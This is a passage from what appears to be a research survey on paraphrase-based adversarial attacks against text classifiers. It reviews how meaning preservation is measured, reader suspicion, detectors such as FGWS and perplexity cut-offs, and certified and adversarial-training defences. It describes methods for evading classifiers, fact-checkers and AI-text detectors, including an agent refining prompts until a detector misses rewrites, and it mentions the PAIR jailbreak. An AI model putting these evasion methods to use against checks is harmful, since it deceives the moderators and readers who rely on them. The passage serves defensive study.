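| Entailment in both directions | Reversals, and facts that the rewrite adds or drops | Anything the entailment model gets wrong, and changes to questions |
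| Class-based filter | Phrases typical of another class | Any change of fact that is neutral between the classes |
| Language-model judge | Most obvious changes of content | Vague or wordy rewrites, and some hedges |
| Human raters | Most changes that matter to a reader | Subtle changes, especially when raters are in a hurry |

Entailment in both directions is, in principle, the strictest automatic check, but some attacks use a weaker version. Roth and colleagues, for instance, only check for contradictions. One of their successful attacks changes a financial sentence saying that net sales "decreased to EUR 49.8 million from EUR 59.9 million" to "Net sales were limited to EUR 49.8 million from EUR 59". The new sentence passed their checks, although the earlier figure is 0.9 million lower and "limited" is vaguer than "decreased". A two-way entailment check should reject it, provided that the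 model can detect differences between numbers.

Questions are harder to check this way because they don't make a claim that could follow from another statement. Roth and colleagues also attacked a classifier that sorts questions by the type of answer they need. Their model changed "Where does one find Rider College?" to "How does one find Rider College?", and they present this as an example of keeping the meaning. But "where" asks for a place and "how" could be asking for directions, so the correct class may well have changed.

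A language-model judge can handle questions, numbers and negations with one prompt. *perturber* (2026), which describes a service for making harmless changes to text, tested such a judge on edits meant to preserve meaning and on edits that deliberately changed the content. The judge rated the meaning as unchanged in 67% of the first group on average (74% for word-level edits) and in 15% of the second. The paper combines the judge with edit distance so that nearly unchanged texts don't count as evidence that a method preserves meaning.

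An error rate of 15% is decent for a single check, but an attacker makes many attempts. If a judge wrongly accepts 15% of content-changing rewrites, and its errors are independent, the chance that at least one of ten such rewrites gets through is

$$1 - 0.85^{10} \approx 0.80$$

The errors probably aren't independent, because a judge that rejects one version of a claim will tend to reject similar versions. So the true figure is likely below 80%, but still well above 15%.

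Language models used as judges are also too lenient about vagueness. *SPARTA* (2025) studies paraphrased instructions for models that find objects in images. One paraphrase described a sauce so indirectly that it could have been oil or dressing, but language models still rated the paraphrase as valid. To fix this, the paper adds a similarity threshold and a filter for suspicious patterns in the text. Similarity scores may be most useful as a secondary check like this.

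The measured rate of meaning loss also depends on which model judges the paraphrases. In *Privacy Personalization Trade offs in LLMs* (2026), two models checked the same 250 paraphrased profiles, each made up of a person's tweets. GPT-4.1 flagged 6 as having lost their meaning, while Gemini 2.0 Flash flagged 20. Most profiles kept their meaning by either count, but the failure rate was more than three times as high with Gemini as the judge.

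Human raters are the usual standard for all these checks, but they disagree too. Bethany and colleagues had three people judge 200 pairs of original and rewritten claims, and used their answers to set the thresholds for the automatic similarity scores. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

where $P_o$ is how often pairs of raters agree and $P_e$ is how often they would agree by chance. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The raters reached 1.0 on whether a claim was coherent but only 0.610 on whether it meant the same as the original. If chance agreement were 50%, a kappa of 0.610 would mean that two raters agreed about 80% of the time. So they would disagree about one pair in five, and no automatic check can match all of them on those pairs.

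Bethany and colleagues acknowledge that the 200 pairs came from a validation set rather than from finished attacks. The thresholds are therefore less trustworthy than they look, because the output of a repeated attack will contain more texts that the checks misjudged than an ordinary sample of paraphrases does.

### Meaning changes without an attack

Rewriting can change a text's meaning even when nobody is trying to fool a model. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) examined this using 86 student essays about self-driving cars. The students wrote the essays in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and revised them after getting an expert's comments. The researchers gave the first drafts and the same comments to three language models: GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku. Some prompts asked for a general revision, and others asked only for minimal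 edits or grammar corrections.

In one essay, a student argued that America was perhaps not ready for self-driving cars because "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons". When asked to fix only the grammar, Claude Haiku wrote that "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits". It kept the student's conclusion, so a classifier that sorts essays into "for" and "against" should give both versions the same label. But the comparison is now the opposite of the student's and no longer supports that conclusion.

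The models also changed more than the instructions called for. When asked for minimal edits, they used 40 to 87% more adjectives and 31 to 56% fewer pronouns. A model's revision shifted the essays' sentence vectors further than the student's own revision did, and all three models shifted them in much the same direction.

There are two reasons to be cautious about how much meaning was lost. First, the main measure is the distance between sentence vectors, and encoders react to wording, so some of that distance must come from changes in style. Abdulhai and colleagues got similar results with other encoders, but those could have the same problem. Second, the models had also received the expert's comments, some of which were about content, so the instruction to "fix only the grammar" may have been confusing. This could explain why Claude Haiku added a remark about production costs to the same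 passage, but it is a much less convincing explanation for the reversed comparison.

All three are small, cheap models from 2025, and stronger ones may follow such instructions better. But attackers often choose cheap models because they need many rewrites. An instruction to keep the meaning is therefore weak evidence that the rewritten text has kept it.

### When is keeping the label enough?

How much a change in meaning matters depends on what the adversarial text is for. A developer testing a sentiment classifier needs only the sentiment to stay the same. If a rewrite turns a complaint about clam chowder into one about onion soup and the classifier calls it positive, the classifier is still wrong. The developer can also use the text for adversarial training, because its label is still correct. For these purposes, PLAT's 77.1% is the relevant figure and its 39.8% hardly matters.

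In entailment datasets, a small change in meaning is more likely to make the label wrong, because the label depends on whether one particular statement follows from the text. In an example from Lei and colleagues, a driver says they will "have to do something sooner or later" about a car that uses too much oil, and the statement to check is that the car might need some work. CLARE changed "something" to "nothing", so the statement no longer follows. PLAT garbled the part about keeping oil in the car, which loses a fact but doesn't change the label. If the statement had been about oil, PLAT's edit would have been the invalid one. An attacker therefore can't tell which facts are safe to change without looking at the statement.

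A rewritten factual claim keeps its label only if it keeps nearly all of its meaning. Changing a date, a number or a name can make a false claim true, and so can adding a hedge such as "reportedly". Hedging makes the successful rewrites in Bethany and colleagues' study hard to interpret. They argue that the rewrites changed style and not substance, and point out that the BERTScores stayed well above the threshold. But those scores don't show whether a fact-checker should give a hedged claim the same verdict.

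Some attackers also need the rewritten text to keep its meaning. A researcher who rewords an abstract to get a better score from an automated reviewer still wants it to describe their results. *Paraphrasing Adversarial Attack on LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026) compares an attack built for this purpose with PAIR, a method for getting language models to ignore their safety training. PAIR doesn't explicitly require the meaning to be kept, and the abstracts it rewrote read fairly naturally but lost too much of the original content to be useful.

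Human raters in that study judged whether the meaning was completely different, partly different or the same. This is more informative than the yes-or-no question PLAT's volunteers answered, where a review that praises the wrong food gets the same "no" as one that reverses the customer's opinion.

### The bias from scoring only successes

Researchers usually measure the quality of an attack only on the texts that fooled the victim model. Xu and colleagues point out that a failed attack may have changed nothing, so counting it would make the attack's output look more fluent and more similar to the original than it is.

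However, scoring only the successes also favours rewrites that reverse the meaning, as probably happened with StyleAdv. Suppose a rewriter produces 1,000 versions of negative reviews, and 100 of them accidentally become positive. Suppose also that the classifier recognises 90 of those 100 as positive. The table shows what happens with a weaker and a stronger classifier:

| | Weaker classifier | Stronger classifier |
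|---|---|---|
| Error rate on the 900 faithful rewrites | 5% | 1% |
| Faithful rewrites that fool it | 45 | 9 |
| Reversed rewrites that count as successes | 90 | 90 |
| Share of "successes" that are invalid | 67% | 91% |

The rewriter is the same in both columns and keeps the original meaning 90% of the time, but most of its apparent successes are invalid. The problem gets worse as classifiers improve, because they make fewer real mistakes. When an attack has a modest success rate against a very good model, most of its apparent successes may be texts that the model classified correctly.

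Xu and colleagues found some sign of this effect when they tested HotFlip, a white-box attack that replaces words, on short restaurant reviews. When HotFlip could replace only one word, it lowered the classifier's accuracy from 96.8% to 92.5%, and judges gave the original sentiment to just 44% of the texts that fooled the classifier. With a higher limit, accuracy fell to 75.3% and judges gave the original sentiment to 57%. One explanation is that replacing a single word rarely fools the classifier unless it changes the opinion. But each figure comes from only 50 texts, and another attack in the same test showed no such rise.

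Selecting rewrites that fool the classifier does little harm if the rewriter almost never reverses a text's sentiment. This seems to be true of Roth and colleagues' untrained paraphraser, because the raters saw only texts that had fooled the classifier, and all of them kept their sentiment.

PLAT's 39.8% also covers only successful attacks, and the phrases that BART suggests may be more faithful on average. To find out, Lei and colleagues would have needed to ask the volunteers about a random sample of all the rewrites, including those that failed. The plain paraphrases that Pfründer and colleagues collected would also work as a comparison, because Llama wrote them without trying to fool the lie detector. If raters compared both the paraphrases and the adversarial rewrites with the full original stories, the difference would show how much meaning is lost because of the attack itself.

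## Are rewritten texts harder to detect than word substitutions?

Phrase-level rewrites are probably harder for programs to detect than word substitutions, because they contain fewer odd words, but rewriting a whole text in another style may make detection easier. It is much less clear how human readers would react, because researchers have mostly tested readers' suspicion on texts with changed words or letters.

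### Does an attack have to go unnoticed?

*Sample Attackability in Natural Language Adversarial Attacks* (2023) states the traditional view, from research on images, that an attack must be hard for people to notice. *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2019), a survey, adds that invalid words and broken syntax make an attack hard to use against a real system. It accepts such errors only when the goal is to make a model more robust.

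Nobody can change a text as invisibly as an image, because anyone who compares the two versions will see the difference. *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* (2020) therefore separates attacks intended to keep the text looking like the original from those intended to preserve its meaning. Readers rarely have the original, so detection depends on whether the altered text looks suspicious by itself.

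*Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2022) argues that security research should start from what real attackers want. One of its examples is an attacker trying to get an offensive message past a web filter. The victim will understand the insult even if the changes to the wording are obvious, so the attacker has no reason to hide them.

Tonni, Faustini and Dras (2025), in *Graded Suspiciousness of Adversarial Texts to Humans*, respond with cases in which the reader has to believe the text. A fake review is useless if customers dismiss it as computer-generated. A phishing email has to get past a spam filter and then convince a person who may have learned to look for bad grammar. Dyrmishi and colleagues go further, claiming that unnatural texts are not relevant threats at all. They apply this claim to hate speech too, where it is hard to defend because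 an insult doesn't have to look natural to hurt someone. In their conclusion, they are more moderate and let the criteria depend on the attacker's purpose.

On this reading, the two sides barely disagree. A fluent rewrite is most useful to attackers when their text has to persuade someone, which is also when they need to avoid suspicion. An attacker who only wants to insult people can misspell a few words instead.

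### What makes readers suspicious?

Tonni and colleagues asked crowdworkers to rate short film reviews from 1 (very confident that a human wrote the text and no computer altered it) to 5 (very confident that a computer altered it). The workers saw one version of each review and never the original beside it. One of the four attacks adds typing errors, such as "gaced" for "graced". The other three replace words:

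| Text | Average rating | Rated 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.05 | 17.1% |
| Genetic attack | 2.23 | 21.6% |
| TextFooler | 2.24 | 21.2% |
| Typing errors | 2.55 | 30.0% |
| BAE | 2.68 | 35.3% |

The differences between the originals and the first two attacks were just short of statistically significant. When Tonni and colleagues told another group that most of the sentences were altered, the ratings rose slightly but their order stayed the same.

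These readers seem far less suspicious than Dyrmishi and colleagues' participants, who judged 60.3% of word substitutions to be computer-altered. Tonni and colleagues suggest that counting every rating above 1 as suspicion makes the results agree better, which gives 71% for the altered texts. But the same rule gives 61% for the originals, compared with 21.4% in the earlier study. The gap between altered and original texts is about 10 points under either rule, compared with 39 points in the earlier study. BAE was also one of the least suspected attacks in the earlier study but the most suspected in the later one.

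Individual ratings are even less reliable. Three people rated each of 315 sentences, and all three gave the same rating to only 43. Tonni and colleagues measured disagreement on a scale from 0 to 1.33 and got 0.61, which they take as a sign of some shared intuition. Drawing ratings at random from the overall mix would have given about 0.70, so the shared intuition is quite weak.

Altered texts appear to arouse much less suspicion when they are clear. Participants in Dyrmishi and colleagues' study suspected 86.8% of the altered texts they rated least clear, but only 25.5% of those they rated clearest, which is close to the 21.4% for unaltered originals. This is a good reason to expect that a clear rewrite would escape suspicion, although the study tested only word substitutions.

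Their results for grammar are harder to interpret because they may have swapped the "yes" and "no" answers in the analysis. They conclude that grammatical errors don't make readers more suspicious, but the questionnaire asked whether each text *respects* grammar rules, and the paper treats "yes" as a report of errors. If the answers are switched back, readers suspected 73.0% of the texts with errors and 44.6% of those without. A swap would also explain why BERT-Attack has the fewest errors when readers see the altered text alone but the most when they compare it with the original. If the answers were swapped, PLAT's better grammar should help it avoid suspicion.

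### Making word substitutions less suspicious

Tonni and colleagues also built a program that predicts how suspicious readers will find a text. It averages the predictions of two models. One is a BERT model that takes the text as input, and the other uses 322 numbers, including the share of changed words, the number of grammatical errors and a suspicion rating from GPT-4. The averaged prediction has a correlation of 0.515 with the human ratings, so it accounts for about 27% of their variation. The correlation is lowest for BAE's texts, at 0.15, although readers found those texts the most suspicious.

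They then added the program to TextFooler as an extra filter that rejects any candidate with a predicted rating above 2.5. For example, TextFooler had changed "skirmishes for power" to "intermingled for power", while the filtered version produced "struggles for power". Five people compared both versions of 23 reviews and chose the one in each pair that seemed more human. The majority preferred the filtered version for 18 of the reviews.

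By the program's estimate, the ordinary TextFooler had done especially badly on all 23 reviews. The filter lowered their average rating from 2.61 to 2.26, which is about the average for all of TextFooler's texts. Still, the experiment shows that attackers can reduce suspicion without rewriting phrases. A fair test of rewriting should therefore compare it with a filtered word substitution attack, not just with TextFooler's usual output.

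### Would readers suspect a rewrite?

Tonni and colleagues left out phrase-level and paraphrase attacks because researchers had explored them less and the TextAttack library didn't include them. They also point out that a review rewritten from social media style into biblical style would look out of place on a review site. This is a fair objection to one of StyleAdv's five styles, but it doesn't apply to PLAT, because few customers would be surprised to read a review saying that the food "has also somewhat plummeted".

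They expect suspicion to matter for paraphrases too, and cite Lei and colleagues' human evaluation as evidence that PLAT's texts are less grammatical than human writing. But the volunteers in that evaluation compared PLAT only with other attacks. For fluency and grammar, they preferred PLAT 33.1% of the time and CLARE 34.6%, and rated the two equal 32.3% of the time. They preferred PLAT to MAYA by 45% to 26%.

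That evaluation and the one for ValCAT come closest to a comparable reader study of rewritten text, but both measured fluency, not suspicion. Fluent text can still look suspicious, as a Bible verse would among restaurant reviews. A better test would mix original reviews with versions altered by PLAT and TextFooler and have people rate them all on Tonni and colleagues' scale.

Measuring a text's similarity to the original is a poor substitute for testing whether it looks suspicious. Tonni and colleagues compared suspicion ratings with eleven automatic measures of overlap or similarity, and the strongest correlation was only −0.138. This suggests that a rewrite that shares few words with its original won't necessarily look suspicious, although the study only tested texts with fairly small changes.

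### Detecting rare words

Word substitution attacks tend to replace common words with rarer ones. Mozes, Stenetorp and colleagues (2020), in *Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions for Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples*, measured this by counting how often each word occurs in the classifier's training data. When PWWS attacked long film reviews, the words it removed were typically about 12 times as common as the words it put in.

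Their detector, called FGWS, tries to undo such changes:

1. Find every word in the text that is rarer than a set limit.
2. Look up its synonyms in WordNet and the words with the nearest vectors.
3. Replace it with the most common of these, if that is more common than the word itself.
4. Run the classifier on the new text $x'$ as well as the submitted text $x$.

If $c$ is the class that the classifier gave to the submitted text, FGWS flags the text when

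$$F_c(x) - F_c(x') > \gamma$$

where $\gamma$ is a threshold that the defender chooses. A higher threshold gives fewer false alarms but misses more attacks.

In one example, PWWS changed "a smart sweet and playful romantic comedy" to "a impertinent odoriferous and playful romantic comedy". The classifier's prediction went from positive with 99.9% confidence to negative with 56.3% confidence. FGWS changed the two words back to "smart" and "sweet", and the confidence in "negative" fell to about 0.1%.

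The table shows how many successful attacks on RoBERTa the detector caught. DISP is an earlier detector that uses two BERT models to find and repair altered words, and its false alarm rates were almost the same:

| Attack and texts | Caught by FGWS | Caught by DISP | False alarms, FGWS |
|---|---|---|---|
| PWWS, long film reviews | 76.4% | 66.2% | 9.3% |
| Genetic attack, long film reviews | 81.5% | 70.4% | 9.3% |
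| PWWS, short film reviews | 65.6% | 59.6% | 11.4% |
| Genetic attack, short film reviews | 57.0% | 57.2% | 11.4% |

The false alarms would be a serious problem on a real site. Suppose 100 of 10,000 reviews are PWWS attacks. At the rates for long reviews, FGWS would catch 76 of them but also flag about 921 unaltered reviews, so more than nine in ten flagged reviews would be false alarms.

A rewrite can avoid rare words. When RewritingSampler produced "EU puts Turkey on track for full membership", every word was common in news items. Moving the clause about the boiler in the tenant's review adds no new words, so the word frequencies stay the same. The phrase "also somewhat plummeted" contains a fairly rare word, but the customer wrote that word.

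FGWS might still catch some rewrites by accident. Attacks often stop as soon as the prediction changes, so the wrong class may score only slightly higher than the correct one. Replacing any rare word, even one from the original text, could then restore the correct prediction. Mozes and colleagues tested only word substitutions, so their results don't show how often this would happen.

An attacker who knows about FGWS could also choose only replacements that are as common as the original words. In preliminary experiments, this restriction made word-level attacks much weaker because it left too few candidates. A phrase-level attack has far more candidates, so the same restriction would probably weaken it less.

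### Detecting improbable text

Perplexity depends on the whole text, not just on its rarest words. Lei and colleagues calculated these averages with GPT-2, using only texts that had fooled the classifier:

| Text | Yelp reviews | AG News |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 51.5 | 62.8 |
| PLAT | 56.8 | 80.3 |
| CLARE | 65.2 | 97.2 |
| MAYA | 78.9 | 168.6 |
| TextFooler | 101.1 | 339.0 |
| StyleAdv | 132.0 | 111.3 |

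PLAT was closest to the originals on both datasets. Its perplexity was also much lower than that of a variant that replaced phrases with TextFooler's synonyms, which reached 92.8 on Yelp. Some of that difference may again be due to BART.

A defender could flag every text above a certain perplexity. On Yelp, a cut-off of 90 is above the average perplexity for PLAT, CLARE and MAYA but below the average for TextFooler and StyleAdv. These averages don't show how many individual texts the cut-off would catch, because ordinary reviews also vary in perplexity.

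To get a rough idea, suppose the logarithm of perplexity follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.4 for every kind of text. About two thirds of texts would then be within a factor of 1.5 of the typical value. This spread is invented, but the differences between attacks come from the measured averages. If $m$ is an attack's average perplexity, $m_0$ is the average for the originals and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, a cut-off that wrongly flags 5% of the originals catches a share

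$$1 - \Phi\left(1.645 - \frac{\ln(m/m_0)}{0.4}\right)$$

of the attacks. For Yelp, that cut-off is about 92. The results are:

| Attack | Caught, Yelp | Caught, AG News |
|---|---|---|
| PLAT | 8% | 15% |
| CLARE | 15% | 29% |
| MAYA | 28% | 80% |
| TextFooler | 52% | 99% |
| StyleAdv | 76% | 42% |

On Yelp, the cut-off would flag barely more of PLAT's texts than of the unaltered reviews. A smaller spread would make all the attacks easier to detect, but PLAT would still be the hardest.

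In the table, rewritten texts are not consistently harder to detect than word substitutions. CLARE, which changes one word at a time, is harder to detect than MAYA on both datasets, and StyleAdv is the easiest to detect on Yelp. StyleAdv's perplexity is probably high because GPT-2 assigns low probability to restaurant reviews in a biblical or poetic style. Bad grammar doesn't explain it, since StyleAdv's Yelp texts had fewer grammatical errors than the originals. An attacker who kept to an ordinary style might avoid the high perplexity.

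### Does machine rewriting leave its own traces?

A large language model can easily write in an ordinary style, but its text may be recognisable in other ways. In the studies above, GPT-4o's successful rewrites of political claims were longer and used more hedges, and three models changed student essays in much the same direction.

In *Hitting a Moving Target*, Ren, Raghavan and Garg (2026) had language models rewrite human-written abstracts of scientific papers without changing the information, then tested whether detectors could recognise the rewrites. Pangram, a commercial detector, caught 96.0% of the rewrites made with a simple prompt and had almost no false alarms.

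The traces were also easy to hide. The researchers had an AI agent, Claude Code, write new prompts, check which of the resulting texts Pangram caught, and revise the prompts. Bethany and colleagues used a similar loop to fool fact-checkers. With the final prompt, Pangram caught only 27.0% of the rewrites.

Ren and colleagues' own detector caught 93.3% of machine-written texts. Zewe calls this figure accuracy in an article for MIT News, but it doesn't count false alarms. The detector is trained on a collection of texts known to be human and a batch of unlabelled texts that people submit. It learns to accept all the known human texts and as few of the submitted ones as possible.

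Comparing many texts can reveal AI use because texts from the same model and prompt resemble one another. Ren and colleagues mention two professors who asked their students to admit to using AI without permission. An unusual number of the replies contained the words "sincerely apologize", which suggested that students had used AI to write their apologies too, though no single reply would have revealed this.

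The comparison with Pangram isn't quite fair, because the agent designed the prompt to fool Pangram, not the new detector. But the new detector also did well after the agent attacked it directly. In the last of three rounds, it caught 99% of machine-written sentences, while a conventional detector caught 49.2%. The new detector's average accuracy across human and machine text was 94.4%, so it wrongly flagged about 10% of the human sentences.

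The agent wrote its prompt against a fixed version of the detector. The detector's main advantage was that it was then trained on a new batch of texts that included the agent's latest. Without those texts, the same kind of detector could be fooled. A spammer who sends thousands of similar messages would supply such a batch, but someone who disguises a single email would not.

Even honest use of a new model can defeat a fixed detector. When GPT-5.4 came out in March 2026, Pangram recognised only 34.0% of its abstracts as written or assisted by AI. An update in May improved this considerably. (Pangram itself had reported 99.5% for the same model, and Ren and colleagues suggest that differences in prompts or text length might explain the gap.)

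Ren and colleagues also give a limit that no detector can beat. Let $\text{TV}$ be the total variation distance between human and machine text, which is 0 if the two have exactly the same distribution and 1 if they don't overlap at all. Then

$$\text{average accuracy} \le \frac{1 + \text{TV}}{2}$$

If the distance were 0.2, for example, even the best detector would be right only 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The same limit applies to telling attacks from honest texts. However, a detector trained on the right kind of text could still separate the two groups of abstracts almost perfectly.

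However, detecting machine-written text is a different task from detecting an attack. In PLAT's version of the chowder review, nearly every word is the customer's own, so a detector of machine-written text may well classify it as human. People also paraphrased personal stories by hand to fool a lie detector, and those attacks contained no machine-written text.

Mistaking honest text for an attack could be far more common, because many honest people use language models to improve their English. Suppose one review in 1,000 is an attack written by a language model, and a tenth of the honest reviewers used a model to tidy up their text. Even a perfect detector of machine writing would flag about 100 honest reviews for every attack.

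## Do defences against word substitution also stop rewriting?

Defences against word substitution probably do little to stop rewriting, although few researchers have tested this directly. Most of these defences prepare a classifier for particular kinds of word swap, so they give no assurance about text that such swaps can't produce. In the most direct test, a hardened BERT model withstood about a third of TextFooler's attacks but almost none of PLAT's.

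### What a guarantee covers

Some defences come with a certificate, a proof that no permitted change to a particular text can alter the classifier's prediction. Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, trained the first classifiers with such a proof for word substitution. Each word $x_i$ has a list $S(x, i)$ that contains the word itself and up to eight neighbours from counter-fitted word vectors. The certificate covers every text in the set

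$$B(x) = \{\, x' : x'_i \in S(x, i) \text{ for every } i \,\}$$

For the median IMDB film review, this set contains $10^{31}$ texts, far too many to check one by one, but a program can find the worst case without listing them. Suppose a simple classifier gives each word a score and calls a review positive if the total is above zero. If the review has 100 words with six options each, the program needs only 600 scores. It adds up the lowest score at each position, and if this total is still above zero, the classifier calls every version of the review positive.

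Jia and colleagues do something similar for neural networks, using interval bound propagation. It calculates the range of values that each number in the first layer could take under any permitted swap, then the resulting range in each later layer through to the output. The final range may be wider than necessary but is never too narrow, so the certificate is sound.

Their best classifier provably classified 74.2% of IMDB reviews correctly under every permitted combination of swaps. With ordinary training, the same type of network classified only 7.9% correctly when a genetic attack searched for combinations that would fool it. Their training method lowered accuracy on unaltered reviews from 89% to 81%.

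The proof covers only sentences made by replacing words with substitutes from the lists. PLAT's version of the chowder review changes "really plummeted" to "also somewhat plummeted", which adds a word, so it isn't in $B(x)$, whatever words are on the lists. The tenant's sentence with the boiler clause moved to the end isn't in $B(x)$ either. The classifier may still get these right, but the certificate doesn't guarantee it. Jia and colleagues leave insertions and deletions to future work.

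The method is also hard to apply to larger models. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reports no usable result for BERT, because the ranges grow exponentially with the number of layers. The paper's own method certified 90.58% of Yelp reviews, but again only against word substitution.

### Counting edits instead of listing words

Later certificates drop the list and limit the number of edits. In *CERT-ED*, Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2024) allow any words to be inserted, deleted or replaced, up to a maximum number of edits called the radius. They adapted the idea from *RS-Del* (2023), which they say had been applied only to detecting malware.

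The classifier deletes each word of the text with probability $p$, often 90%, and classifies what is left. It repeats this 1,000 times and gives the most common answer. If an attacker has replaced two words, both disappear in $0.9^2 = 81\%$ of the trials, so at most 19% of the votes can change. Let $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ be the vote shares of the two leading classes, with a margin for sampling error. The prediction is safe against $r$ edits if

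$$\mu_1 - \mu_2 \ \ge\ 2\,(1 - p^r)$$

Even a unanimous vote gives a difference of only 1, so $p^r$ must be at least one half. With 90% of the words deleted ($p = 0.9$), this allows at most six edits, however long the text is. Deleting 95% raises the maximum to 13 but leaves the classifier with very little text.

| Texts | Average length | Accuracy, ordinary model | Accuracy, CERT-ED | Median radius |
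|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 38 words | 94.8% | 93.3% | 2 edits |
| IMDB film reviews | 231 words | 93.5% | 88.3% | 2 edits |
| Spam emails | 228 words | 98.0% | 97.8% | 6 edits |

A radius of 2 would just cover the two edits to the chowder review, but most rewrites are much larger. Moving the boiler clause takes 16 edits. In a typical AG News item of 46 words, PLAT changed the equivalent of roughly 16 words, MAYA about 29 and even TextFooler about 13.

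Even a small radius can also cover edits that should change the answer. If a classifier has a certificate of radius 2 for "I would recommend this place", it must give the same answer for "I would not recommend this place". This matters less in a long review, where other sentences usually make the opinion clear. But Huang and colleagues suspect that the importance of single words such as "not" explains why accuracy fell most on IMDB. *AdaptDel* (2025) makes the deletion rate adaptable but still measures an attack by its number of edits, so its certificates don't distinguish a harmless rewrite from a reversal either.

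A defence can work in practice against attacks that its guarantee doesn't cover. RanMASK, an older method that hides random words, has a certificate only for substitutions. But when Huang and colleagues attacked it with CLARE, which also inserts and merges words, its accuracy on AG News was still 77.3%. The undefended model's accuracy was 29.5%, and that of CERT-ED, whose certificate does cover insertions, was 67.9%.

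These figures probably overstate how well both defences work. Each attack had to finish within ten minutes, less time than a patient attacker would have, and Huang and colleagues counted an unfinished attack as a failure. RanMASK is slower than CERT-ED, so CLARE averaged only 4,253 queries against it, compared with 8,891 against CERT-ED. The five attacks tested change only words or characters, so the results show little about phrase-level attacks and nothing about sentence-level ones.

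### The TAVAT test

Lei and colleagues did test rewrites against a hardened model. They used TAVAT, a form of adversarial training that slightly shifts the vectors of words while the model learns. This is a bit like swapping each word for a close synonym, so it should help most against attacks that do the same. The results for BERT on Yelp reviews were:

| Attack | Success, ordinary model | Success, TAVAT | Edit distance, ordinary model | Edit distance, TAVAT |
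|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 94.5% | 64.2% | 0.11 | 0.23 |
| CLARE | 97.3% | 92.5% | 0.07 | 0.12 |
| MAYA | 97.0% | 98.6% | 0.43 | 0.57 |
| PLAT | 98.4% | 99.2% | 0.17 | 0.28 |

TAVAT cut TextFooler's success rate by 30 percentage points but did not reduce PLAT's or MAYA's. Both of those rates rose slightly, probably by chance, since 0.8 points is about eight reviews in 1,000.

However, TAVAT did make the attacks harder. PLAT had to change about 65% more of each text, or roughly 36 words of a typical review instead of 22. The perplexity of its output hardly changed (56.8 against the ordinary model, 55.7 against TAVAT), while TextFooler's rose from 101.1 to 185.5. So TAVAT made TextFooler's output much easier to detect, but not PLAT's.

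CLARE's result suggests that a defence's success doesn't depend only on whether an attack changes words or phrases. CLARE is a word-level attack but lost only five points. Its words come from a language model and often aren't synonyms, so training on nearby vectors shouldn't help much. When CLARE turns "love" into "hate", a good classifier should change its answer, and no defence should prevent this.

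The same problem makes PLAT's 99.2% hard to interpret. In the human evaluation, about three quarters of its successful texts kept their sentiment, but those texts came from attacks on the ordinary model. PLAT changed more of each review against TAVAT, so the share that kept their sentiment may well be lower. Lei and colleagues conclude that PLAT raises a new robustness problem for current defences. That seems right for TAVAT on Yelp, but the evidence covers only one defence and one dataset, on which PLAT almost never fails. A test on AG News or MNLI could show whether TAVAT gives partial protection.

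### Training on rewrites

A developer who expects rewrites can add them to the training data. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *MPAT*, combine them with two kinds of word-level change:

1. Parse each training text and paraphrase the whole sentence and each phrase in it, much as MAYA does.
2. Discard any paraphrase with a higher perplexity than the original.
3. Replace 35% of the words with random synonyms from WordNet.
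4. Pick one of the resulting versions at random and train on it instead of the original, while slightly shifting the word vectors.

The training also penalises the model if its internal representation of the altered text differs much from that of the original. On unaltered text, MPAT raised BERT's accuracy by 0.2 to 0.6 points across the three datasets. On IMDB reviews, it raised accuracy from 43.7% to 86.0% under attack by TextFooler, and from 11.2% to 79.6% under BERT-Attack.

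Some of the results look odd. One defended network correctly classified 88.2% of a set of unaltered reviews but 93.7% of the versions altered by BERT-Attack. An attack aimed at the defended network shouldn't raise its accuracy. Perhaps Zhang and colleagues generated the altered texts against the undefended network and reused them on the defended one, which would make the defence look stronger than it is.

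They attacked MPAT only with PWWS, TextFooler and BERT-Attack, all of which replace single words, so the paper can't show whether training on paraphrases protects against paraphrases. But it does show how well such training carries over to word substitution. This table gives BERT's accuracy on attacked text when Zhang and colleagues left out parts of the method. The attack appears to be PWWS:

| Training | IMDB | AG News | SNLI |
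|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 59.4% | 71.8% | 71.3% |
| Paraphrases only | 60.4% | 73.3% | 75.7% |
| Synonyms only | 72.1% | 85.0% | 77.6% |
| Synonyms and shifted vectors | 78.6% | 83.6% | 82.9% |
| All three | 83.9% | 89.2% | 87.7% |

Paraphrases alone improved BERT by one to four points, much less than synonyms did on IMDB and AG News. They helped older networks more, for instance raising an LSTM from 21.6% to 44.5% on IMDB. When Zhang and colleagues added paraphrases to the other two changes, BERT gained about five more points. Resistance therefore seems to carry over only partly from rewriting to word substitution, and it probably doesn't carry over much better in the other direction. Huang and colleagues cite earlier work that similarly found that adversarial training protects well against the attack used in training and less well against others.

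Zhang and colleagues tested three attacks, all of the same kind. Their experiments therefore don't support their claim that paraphrases keep a model robust against a wide range of attacks.

### Learning from wrong labels

Training on rewrites can teach a model wrong labels, because each rewrite keeps the label of its original. If a paraphraser turns a complaint into praise, for example, the model learns to label that praise negative. Training on good synonyms mostly avoids this risk.

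Kassem and Saad trained classifiers on the original texts plus rewrites from SCPN, StyleAdv or their own attack, TPRL. The table gives accuracy on unaltered film reviews (SST-2), and then accuracy on attacked texts before and after this training. Each model apparently faced only the attack that it had trained on, and the scores for attacked text seem to combine several datasets:

| Rewrites added | BERT-base, unaltered | BERT-base, attacked | RoBERTa-large, unaltered | RoBERTa-large, attacked |
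|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.9% | | 93.7% | |
| SCPN | 89.7% | 69.4% → 68.7% | 49.9% | 82.5% → 75.6% |
| StyleAdv | 87.9% | 30.6% → 54.3% | 49.9% | 28.0% → 52.3% |
| TPRL | 91.2% | 34.8% → 42.3% | 94.7% | 40.3% → 49.2% |

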